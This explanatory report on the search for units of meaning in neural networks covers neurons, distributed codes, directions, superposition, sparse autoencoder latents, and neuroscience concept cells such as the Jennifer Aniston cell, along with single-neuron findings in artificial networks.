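# From single neurons to superposition to sparse autoencoder features: the search for units of meaning in neural networks

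## Neurons, directions and features

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units and the adjustable numbers, or weights, that connect them. Engineers design the procedure that sets the weights during training, but they do not choose what the finished network computes with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what it computes by examining the numbers inside it. They have long looked for units of meaning, which are parts of the network's activity that each stand for something a person can name. They began with single neurons. Many then turned to directions, which are patterns across a whole group of neurons, and from about 2023 they trained small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract such patterns in very large numbers. Work from 2026 has made the single neuron a serious candidate again.

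The choice of unit matters because every later explanation depends on it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. If a part responds to both French text and computer code, finding that it raises the probability of some answer does not show which of the two was responsible. The same problem affects circuits, the small sets of connected units that researchers use to explain a particular behaviour, because a circuit diagram is unclear if the labels on its nodes are unclear.

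### What a neuron computes

An artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 1, −2 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 2, 1 and 3 give a total of 2 − 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −1 and the output is 0. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

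A layer contains many such neurons, and each produces one number for a given input. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Most of the networks in the later history are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a residual stream: a running sum that starts as a representation of the token itself and to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and this is where a transformer's neurons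 sit. In the standard version, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, the MLP adds to the stream the vector

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the current state of the stream. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, b₁ holds the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. Each column of W₂ is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream, scaled by that neuron's activation, and b₂ is a constant. Some newer models, including Meta's Llama 3, use a variant with an extra gating step.

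The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and all of them have added their output to the stream.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

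Suppose that ten neurons, each either on or off, have to represent a set of things. The simplest scheme gives each thing its own neuron, so ten neurons can represent ten things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and said it was appealing because the layout of the network matches the layout of the knowledge. If each thing instead switches on a different pair of neurons, ten neurons can represent 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 things. If any pattern of on and off is allowed, they can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. These differences grow quickly with the number of neurons. A hundred neurons can represent 100 things in a local code, about 75 million with exactly five neurons on at a time, and about 10³⁰ with no restriction.

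A code is sparse if each item activates only a small fraction of the neurons, and dense if a typical item activates about half of them. A code is distributed if each item involves several neurons and each neuron takes part in several items. The 45-name and 1,024-name codes are both distributed.

Codes with greater capacity are harder to read. With a local code, an observer can tell what is present by looking at one neuron, and two items can be present at once without confusion. But *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) points out that the items share no neurons, so whatever a network learns about one does not carry over to similar ones. With a dense code, an observer has to look at every neuron to identify anything, and two superimposed patterns may be impossible to separate, though the code can survive the failure of some neurons. Foldiak and Endres consider sparse codes a favourable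 compromise, but even these can be ambiguous. If neurons 1 to 4 are all on in the 45-name code, the items could be 1-2 and 3-4, 1-3 and 2-4, or 1-4 and 2-3.

How readable a code is depends on how its patterns are assigned to objects, as well as on how many neurons are on. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), a note by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, works through examples with coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. In one of them, adapted here to ten neurons, five neurons stand for five colours and the other five for five shapes, and each object switches on one of each. This code covers 25 objects, every neuron has a plain meaning, and anything the network learns about red applies to red things of all shapes. If the same objects are instead assigned 25 pairs of neurons chosen at random from the 45 possible, the code is just as sparse, but none of its neurons means anything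 in particular. So sparsity alone does not make a code readable, and the parts of the code also have to correspond to the parts of the thing represented.

The colour-and-shape code has two limitations that a local code does not. It cannot distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from a red square next to a blue circle, because both pairs switch on the same four neurons. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the code also cannot pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, because the weights for the two wanted objects add up to the same total as the weights for the two unwanted ones.

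In another of Thorpe's codes, green things switch on neurons A and B together, and each of these neurons also responds to other colours. The sum of A and B, rather than any single neuron, stands for green. This sum is a simple case of a direction.

### Concepts as directions

A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of an activation vector. For example, suppose that French text moves three neurons in the proportions 2 : 2 : 1. Scaled to length one, the French direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and French at strength 6 gives the activation vector (4, 4, 2). Suppose also that questions have the direction (2/3, −1/3, −2/3), so that a question at strength 3 gives (2, −1, −2). If the two vectors add, a question in French produces (6, 3, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, this example allows negative outputs, which ReLU would not.

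Someone watching single neurons would now go wrong. The third neuron is at zero, although French text on its own activates it, and the first neuron's value of 6 mixes the two concepts. The dot product separates them. Multiply each entry of the activation vector by the matching entry of the direction, and add up:

- French: 6 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 6
- Question: 6 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 − 0 × 2/3 = 3

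Both strengths can be recovered exactly, because the two directions are perpendicular. Three neurons allow at most three mutually perpendicular directions. With more than three features, each readout picks up a little of the others. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons and so accept this interference. A single neuron is also a direction, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first neuron.

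A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also a dot product. A neuron in the next layer whose weights match the French direction therefore receives the strength of French in one step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to represent things as directions, because a layer would need more steps to extract information stored in most other formats.

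### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks in general work like the three-neuron example goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It says that an activation vector is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength:

h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + α₃(x)φ₃ + …

x is the input, h(x) is the activation vector, each φ is the fixed direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in this input. For the French question, the strengths were 6 and 3. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, to be a weighted sum. The earlier steps can be nonlinear, and working out whether a text is in French may take many of them.

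Early support came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. In 2013 Mikolov and co-workers found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. Such analogies don't always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used set of embeddings scored 75% on one collection of them and under 30% on a larger one. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the vectors a vision network assigns to images can be added in a similar way. The sum of the vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball approximated the vector for a picture with both. Across ten further examples the effect was statistically significant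 in the network's vectors and absent in the raw pixels, which suggests that it comes from the network, though ten examples is a small sample.

Researchers distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false as a general law, because the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Many examples support the weak version, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that any feature that isn't a direction is not one of the "some". They would rather researchers state the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer and on one set of data.

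An experiment with the board game Othello shows why a claim about linear representation has to specify the feature. In 2023 Nanda and co-workers studied a network trained on records of Othello moves, using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled activation vectors to detect one concept. Linear probes were 99% accurate at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. The earlier colour results had looked like evidence against a linear representation. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. The network did represent the board as a set of directions, but the colour probes missed them because the directions encoded whose disc it was relative to the player about to move.

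### Privileged basis

If features are directions, whether to expect them to coincide with single neurons depends on how the architecture treats the individual coordinates of a vector. If it treats them differently from any other set of axes, researchers say the vector space has a privileged basis.

In an MLP, the choice of axes affects the computation because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the two-neuron vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This is a reason to expect features to line up with the neurons' axes.

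The residual stream has no such step. Layers only add vectors to it and take weighted sums from it. If the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that connects to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically, but each coordinate would hold different numbers. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 212, to have a meaning of its own. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, mostly keep the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis.

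A privileged basis is an incentive and no guarantee. Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

### Features and latents

So far in this report, "feature" has meant a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". No definition satisfies the whole field. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the strength of a feature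 should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

That condition matters because a direction from which an observer can read a concept need not be a unit that the network itself uses. In the earlier example of a local code with one neuron for each coloured shape, a linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on. Yet, as Olah remarks, it seems wrong to say that the network has a "red" feature.

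An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. Each learned unit is called a latent. Training optimizes for accurate reconstruction with few latents active at a time, but does not test whether each latent matches a feature of the network. A latent may match a feature, or it may be a fragment of one or a mixture of several.

Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, and Barez and colleagues write of "SAE features" throughout their survey. Researchers who report extracting millions of features from a model have extracted millions of latents. Sharkey and colleagues prefer the separate word "latent", and they describe a case that shows the difference. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. The latents an SAE learns therefore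 depend in part on its training text.

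## Single-cell recordings in brains and the grandmother cell

Neuroscientists were arguing about local and distributed codes long before anyone could look inside a large artificial network. Much of their evidence came from recordings of single cells. A nerve cell signals with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which a fine electrode near the cell can detect. The experimenter presents different stimuli and notes which ones make the cell fire. The idea that a cell might stand for a concept came partly from these recordings, some of the earliest of which were made in the eyes of frogs.

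### The frog's eye

By 1938 Hartline had found that a cell in the frog's retina responds to changes of light within one patch, its receptive field. Some cells fired when a spot of light came on, some when it went off, and some at both. In 1953 Barlow reported that these on-off cells compare the centre of the patch with its surroundings and are very sensitive to movement. They responded to patterns of light, not just the brightness at a point.

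In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues suspected that spots of light were too limited a test of frog vision. They used magnets to move objects across the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of a frog and recorded from fibres in its optic nerve. They found four main groups of fibres, which responded respectively to sharp edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming.

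The convexity detectors impressed Lettvin and colleagues most. Such a fibre fired when a small dark object entered its field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. It responded to the corner of a large dark square but not to the straight edge. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

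They named each fibre after the quality that excited it most. This rule leaves a choice of names, because "small dark convex object moving against its background" fits the same recordings as well as "bug" does. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of the work at first. By 1964 he and two co-workers agreed with many of the ideas but were still unhappy with the names, according to a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014).

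### Gnostic cells, a joke and a doctrine

In the early 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel showed that cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to lines and edges at particular angles, and that cells at later stages respond to more specific shapes. In a 1967 book, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski reasoned that if each stage is more selective than the one before, the last stage should contain single cells for whole percepts, such as a face, a hand or a place. He called these cells gnostic units, from the Greek for knowledge.

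*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) describes the evidence behind Konorski's serious proposal of gnostic cells. Some people with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, and damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, impairs visual recognition in monkeys. Konorski inferred that gnostic cells of the same type sit together in one area. Within a few years, Gross and co-workers found cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and to faces.

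The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a humorous story that Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969, without knowing of Konorski's proposal. In the story, the neurosurgeon Akakhi Akakhievitch finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, however she appears. He destroys them all in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is and remembers the blintzes his mother cooked, but he doesn't remember her. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

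Even in the joke, thousands of cells represent one concept. Gross's definition of the grandmother cell also allows many copies, provided that they all respond only to the same thing. The familiar objection that a person would forget their grandmother if one cell died therefore does not apply.

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow took a position between two older extremes. William James imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached in 1890, and Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow proposed that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible. He argued that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as those a word represents. In his account, a high firing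 rate means high certainty that the pattern is present. He called these cells cardinals, in contrast to James's pontifical cell, because there are many of them. Olshausen and Field later turned the preference for few active units into a learning procedure.

Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the idea of one cell for one concept lasted because it gave a concrete form to findings of the time that cells were selective, that similar cells clustered together, and that later stages were more specialised. Competing theories were also scarce. Hubel doubted that anyone would find a cell for a grandmother but admitted that he had no good alternative. The term also never acquired an exact meaning. It was unclear whether a grandmother cell should respond to one person's grandmother or to grandmothers in general, and whether her voice or the smell of her house should also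 activate it.

Gross notes that even the most selective face cells usually also fire, more weakly, to several other faces, and that they differ in which aspects of a face affect them. He concludes that a group of these cells, rather than a single one, probably represents a particular face.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Stronger candidates for grandmother cells came from recordings in people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains for 7 to 10 days to find where the seizures began, and chose the positions solely on clinical grounds. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming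 new memories.

In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. For every picture that had made a cell respond, the researchers found three to eight different views of the same subject. Each later test session used about 89 pictures, covering 14 people or things on average, and showed each picture six times, for one second each time. The patients only had to press a key to indicate whether the picture contained a human face.

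In 21 test sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units: 343 single cells and 650 "multi-units", in which they could not separate the spikes of several neighbouring cells. A unit counted as responding if its firing exceeded its resting level by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. By this standard, 132 units (13%) responded to at least one picture, and those units responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

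Of the 132, 51 were invariant, meaning they responded to different pictures of the same subject more consistently than to any of 99 random groupings of pictures. Chance alone would produce only one or two. Of the 51, 38 responded this way to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to food.

One cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, with about five spikes each time. It was almost silent for the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. A photograph and a written name have no visual shape in common, so the cell must have been responding to the person's identity. Eight of the 132 responsive units reacted to a name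 as well as to a picture.

Another unit fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India, but the patient identified both as the Opera House, so the unit seemed to represent one building rather than a mixture of two. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes a later experiment in which patients saw blends of two familiar faces. A cell that responded to Whoopi Goldberg fired when the patient recognised Goldberg in the blend, but not when the patient recognised Bob Marley. Neuroscientists now call such cells concept cells, and researchers have since found artificial neurons that resemble them.

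Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found cells that code for only one thing. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny part of what a person knows. They had also found effective pictures so quickly that they suspected each cell would respond to other things as well. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

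### How many cells for each concept

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analysed 34 recording sessions in 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or 3,696 unit-picture pairs. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells.

If each concept has exactly one cell, the chance that a session contains at least one matching pair is about 3,696 in a billion, or 1 in 270,000. Finding even one such pair therefore makes this version of the grandmother cell hypothesis very hard to believe.

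Gross's definition allows many cells to respond to the same concept. Waydo and colleagues assume that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. If each cell responded to only one concept, and each concept had the same number of cells, the probability that a given cell responds to a given picture would be between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. Experimenters should then see one response every three to eight sessions. They actually found about 16 pictures per session that triggered a response, so a typical cell must respond to many concepts.

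To estimate how many cells respond to a concept, Waydo and colleagues first estimated the probability that a cell responds to a random picture. They began with all values equally likely and used Bayes' rule to find which values best explained the number of pictures that triggered a response in each session. The average estimate was 0.54%, and the most likely value was 0.23%. A looser definition of a response raised the average to 1.2%. At 0.54%, about 5 million of the billion cells respond to a typical concept, and each cell responds to between 50 and 150 concepts. At 0.23%, a little over 2 million cells respond to a typical concept.

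These figures assume that all cells are equally selective, which does not fit the data well. At 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units per session. The average was 8, but those 8 responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted for 16. Some cells are probably less selective than the average suggests, while others respond to none of the pictures. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%.

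Other biases push the estimate up. The pictures showed celebrities, relatives and other things familiar to the patients, which evoke more responses. Electrodes also miss cells that rarely fire. In the hippocampus, an electrode may have 120 to 140 cells within range but typically yields only one to five. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their result as an upper bound. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of cells per concept below a million.

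Another interpretation is more favorable to the grandmother cell hypothesis. The recorded cells might represent a few hundred recent or familiar things rather than everything the person knows. Each cell could then respond to only one or a few of them, although millions of cells would still respond to each one.

### Cells that measure and cells that mix

A cell can also contribute to a code without representing any particular object. In 2017 Chang and Tsao described faces by 50 numbers for shape and appearance, making each face a point in a 50-dimensional space, and recorded from face cells in monkeys. A cell's firing rate rose in proportion to the face's position along one axis of this space, which is the dot product of the face's 50 numbers with a fixed direction. Faces that differed only in directions perpendicular to that axis produced about the same response, even when they looked like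 different people. From the responses of about 200 cells, the researchers could work out where any face lay in the space.

A high firing rate in such a cell means that the face lies far along one axis in a space of face shapes, whereas Barlow had taken it to mean certainty that a particular pattern is present. An experimenter with a hundred photographs could easily confuse the two, because the few faces furthest along the axis would drive the cell hardest and make it look like a detector for those people. This can hardly explain the Halle Berry cell, though, because that cell also responded to her written name, which has no position in a space of face shapes.

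In 2013 Rigotti and co-workers analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and for following rules. The recordings came from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Many of the cells didn't fit a single label because they had mixed selectivity. They responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular position during one of the two tasks.

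Such mixtures can be useful. A weighted sum of the colour-and-shape code could not single out black circles and white triangles, but adding cells that respond specifically to black circles makes this possible. Rigotti and co-workers also found that the variety of combinations in the population shrank when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixtures help with the task. A cell may therefore respond to several things because the combination is useful, and not necessarily because there are too few cells.

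### Localists and their critics

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers urged his colleagues to take the grandmother cell seriously again, arguing that single-cell studies do not support distributed codes. In a passage quoted by The Brains Blog, he complained that the term was mostly used to ridicule the localist view. The discoverers of the Aniston cell disagreed. The title of their 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, had already stated their position, and two of them replied to Bowers in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, 2010).

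Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. A localist can say that the cell that responds to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow stands for the cast of *Friends*, and that a cell that responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda stands for the Jedi. But if any set of related things may count as a concept, finding that a cell responds to additional people or objects can never refute the theory.

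Cells can also acquire new responses quickly. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment by Ison and co-workers, who started with a cell that responded to one picture but not another, for example to Aniston but not the Eiffel Tower. They showed the patient a composite of Aniston at the tower. After several viewings, the cell responded to a picture of the tower without Aniston. A localist would say that the cell's concept must have widened during the experiment. On the sparse-coding view, related concepts share some of their cells, and the new response is the association itself.

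Roy (2020) replied to Barwich in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, arguing that concept cells are grandmother cells by definition. Roy says that a single cell's activity has no meaning of its own in a population code, so cells that do have meanings cannot belong to one. This premise is too strong. In the colour-and-shape code, every neuron has a plain meaning, but it takes two of them to identify an object. Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of the cells in the medial temporal lobe are abstract. In the 2005 recordings, 39% of the *responsive* units were invariant, but these invariant units made up only 5% of all units.

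Recent recordings have found concept cells that respond to smells as well as pictures and words, but they have not settled the dispute. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) reports a cell in the amygdala that fired for a picture of a banana, the smell of a banana and the written word. A cell in the piriform cortex, which processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms and also to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets. A localist might say that this cell represents liquorice and responds to anise because the two are closely related, while a critic might count it as another cell that represents two concepts.

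Other studies examine what concept cells contribute to memory. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (2024) describes concept cells as providing the "what" of a new memory and other cells as providing the "where". According to *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), concept cells reactivate during sleep in a way that reflects the contents of an earlier experience but not the order of events. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, contrast these cells with the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the neocortex. If they are right, the brain uses different codes in different places, and a finding in the hippocampus is weak evidence about the code elsewhere.

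### Untested stimuli, unrecorded cells and unknown readers

A cell's silence when other concepts are shown is weak evidence that it responds to only one. Suppose a person knows 10,000 concepts and a cell responds to 300 of them, or 3%. The probability that it stays silent for 90 randomly chosen concepts is 0.97⁹⁰, or about 6%. Among a few hundred such cells, a dozen or more would pass this test. Testing different views of Aniston can establish that the response is invariant, but it doesn't narrow down which other people might also activate the cell.

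The responses found in an electrode recording also depend on the analysis. In one recording that Rey and colleagues describe, a wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes from several cells. One cell, which produced about 1% of them, responded to the Taj Mahal, but this response became visible only after software sorted the spikes by shape. Even a perfectly sorted recording covers only a few dozen cells out of a billion, so it cannot reveal a pattern that exists only across the rest.

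Establishing whether the brain uses a cell's response is harder still. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that grandmother cells have no causal role, because there are no reported cases of people losing the ability to recognise only one highly familiar object. This argument is weaker than it looks, since neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe typically respond to unrelated things, and an injury would hardly ever destroy the cells for one concept and spare the others. A better reason for doubt is that people who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally. They have difficulty with memory, so any effect of concept cells is more likely to be on memory.

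Rey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which patients saw a blend of two pictures and could make one clearer by controlling the firing of their own concept cells. The cells responded reliably enough for a computer connected to the electrodes to adjust the display, but this does not show that other cells in the brain use the signal in the same way. To find out, experimenters would have to silence or stimulate the cells and observe the effect on memory. The 2005 experiment only recorded the cells' activity, so nobody knows whether the patient would have remembered Jennifer Aniston less well without that cell.

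## Looking at single units in artificial networks

Most of the obstacles to recording neurons in patients don't exist in artificial networks. A researcher can measure every neuron's activity on any number of inputs, hold one neuron at a chosen value, or delete it and see what the network can no longer do. Yet many of the people who first trained such networks didn't expect a single neuron to mean much.

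### The connectionists of 1986

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart wrote a chapter that described local representations but argued for distributed ones.

One of their reasons was generalization, which a local code does not provide. When a network learns, for example, that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights on the connections from the active units. The pattern for gorillas includes many of the same units, so the network now also treats gorillas as more likely to like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it mainly corrects the weights from the units that all apes share, and the units specific to chimpanzees stay associated with liking onions.

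They also showed that units that each respond to a wide range of inputs can together be more accurate than units that each respond to a narrow range. For example, a set of units could encode the position of a dot, with each unit switching on when the dot is inside its own circular zone. If the zones are small and don't overlap, only one unit is on, and the dot could be anywhere in its zone. If the zones are large and overlap, many units are on, and the dot must lie in the small area that all their zones share. For n zones of radius r in k dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. This scheme, which they called coarse coding, works only if few dots are present at once, because when several dots fall in the same zones, the position of each one can no longer be worked out from the active units.

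Studying one unit of a coarse code would reveal only that the dot is somewhere in a large region. Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, called such models subsymbolic because they use the activity of many units to represent what a conventional program represents with one symbol. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), he also pointed out that nobody specifies what values the units in the middle of a network should have, even during training. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what those units compute.

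### A cat neuron and a sentiment neuron

Two experiments, one by researchers at Google and Stanford and one at OpenAI, revived interest in single neurons. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network trained without labels could develop something like a grandmother cell. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 computers for three days. The network was an older kind of sparse autoencoder that learned to reconstruct images, whereas the SAEs of the 2020s reconstruct another network's activation vectors.

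To look for a face detector, Le and colleagues showed the trained network 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 were faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple image filters scored 74%. When they retrained the network without the frames in which a standard program detected faces, the best neuron scored 72.5%.

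The neuron for cat faces became more famous, but it was a weaker detector. It scored 74.8% on a test where answering "no cat" every time would again have scored 64.8%. Even that score is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best neuron and threshold using the same pictures they scored it on. The experiment showed that a neuron can become selective for a category without labels, but not that the neuron responds only to cats or holds most of the network's information about them.

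Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a much cleaner case in text. They spent a month training a single-layer network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fed it film reviews from IMDB and trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A threshold on one unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the network had retained about sentiment.

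They also set the unit's value themselves, which the experimenters who recorded the Jennifer Aniston cell could not do. When they held the unit at +1, the network generated happy reviews ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1 it generated complaints, although some of these also contained positive sentences.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested the claim that the unit held nearly all the information by training new classifiers with and without that unit. It used IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

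| Units available to the classifier | Treebank accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference to how well an outside classifier could read sentiment from the network. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on the Treebank. The rest of the network therefore held plenty of information about sentiment, contrary to what Radford and colleagues had inferred. It is still remarkable that one neuron did nearly as well as a hundred others. And because the deletion test measured only the outside classifier, it does not contradict the finding that setting the neuron's value changes the network's own output.

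The name "sentiment neuron" may also overstate what the unit measures. Radford and colleagues described the unit's value as an estimate of local sentiment that changes as the review goes on. The network's other units also seem to depend heavily on recent text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence, the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units fell from 92% to 52%.

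### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and text

The artificial neurons that most resemble human concept cells are in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with their captions. Gabriel Goh and co-workers described them in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, compares it to the Halle Berry cell, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress and to her written name. This range of responses is unusual in artificial networks. A face-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older vision network, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

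Like some human cells, some artificial neurons are hard to label. Neuron 244 also responds to photographs of real spiders, so it is unclear whether it represents a character, an animal or a loose set of associations. OpenAI's researchers did not find a neuron for Jennifer Aniston alone, but they reported one for the television show *Friends* that fires for her. Localists had proposed *Friends* as the label for the human cell that responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow.

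### Top examples and synthetic images

Researchers mostly name neurons by one of two methods, and Le and colleagues used both. The simpler one is to run a large dataset through the network, collect the inputs that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. The other, feature visualization, builds an input from scratch. It starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In symbols, it searches for

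x* = arg max f(x), with the length of x held fixed

where f(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x. The limit on length stops the procedure from simply making the image ever brighter.

Top examples are real inputs, but they can share properties that have nothing to do with why the neuron fired. If a neuron's top pictures all show dogs on grass, the dog, the grass or the texture of fur might be responsible. Feature visualization helps here because the final image contains only what raised the activation. However, the search can get stuck on one pattern and miss others that would activate the neuron as strongly.

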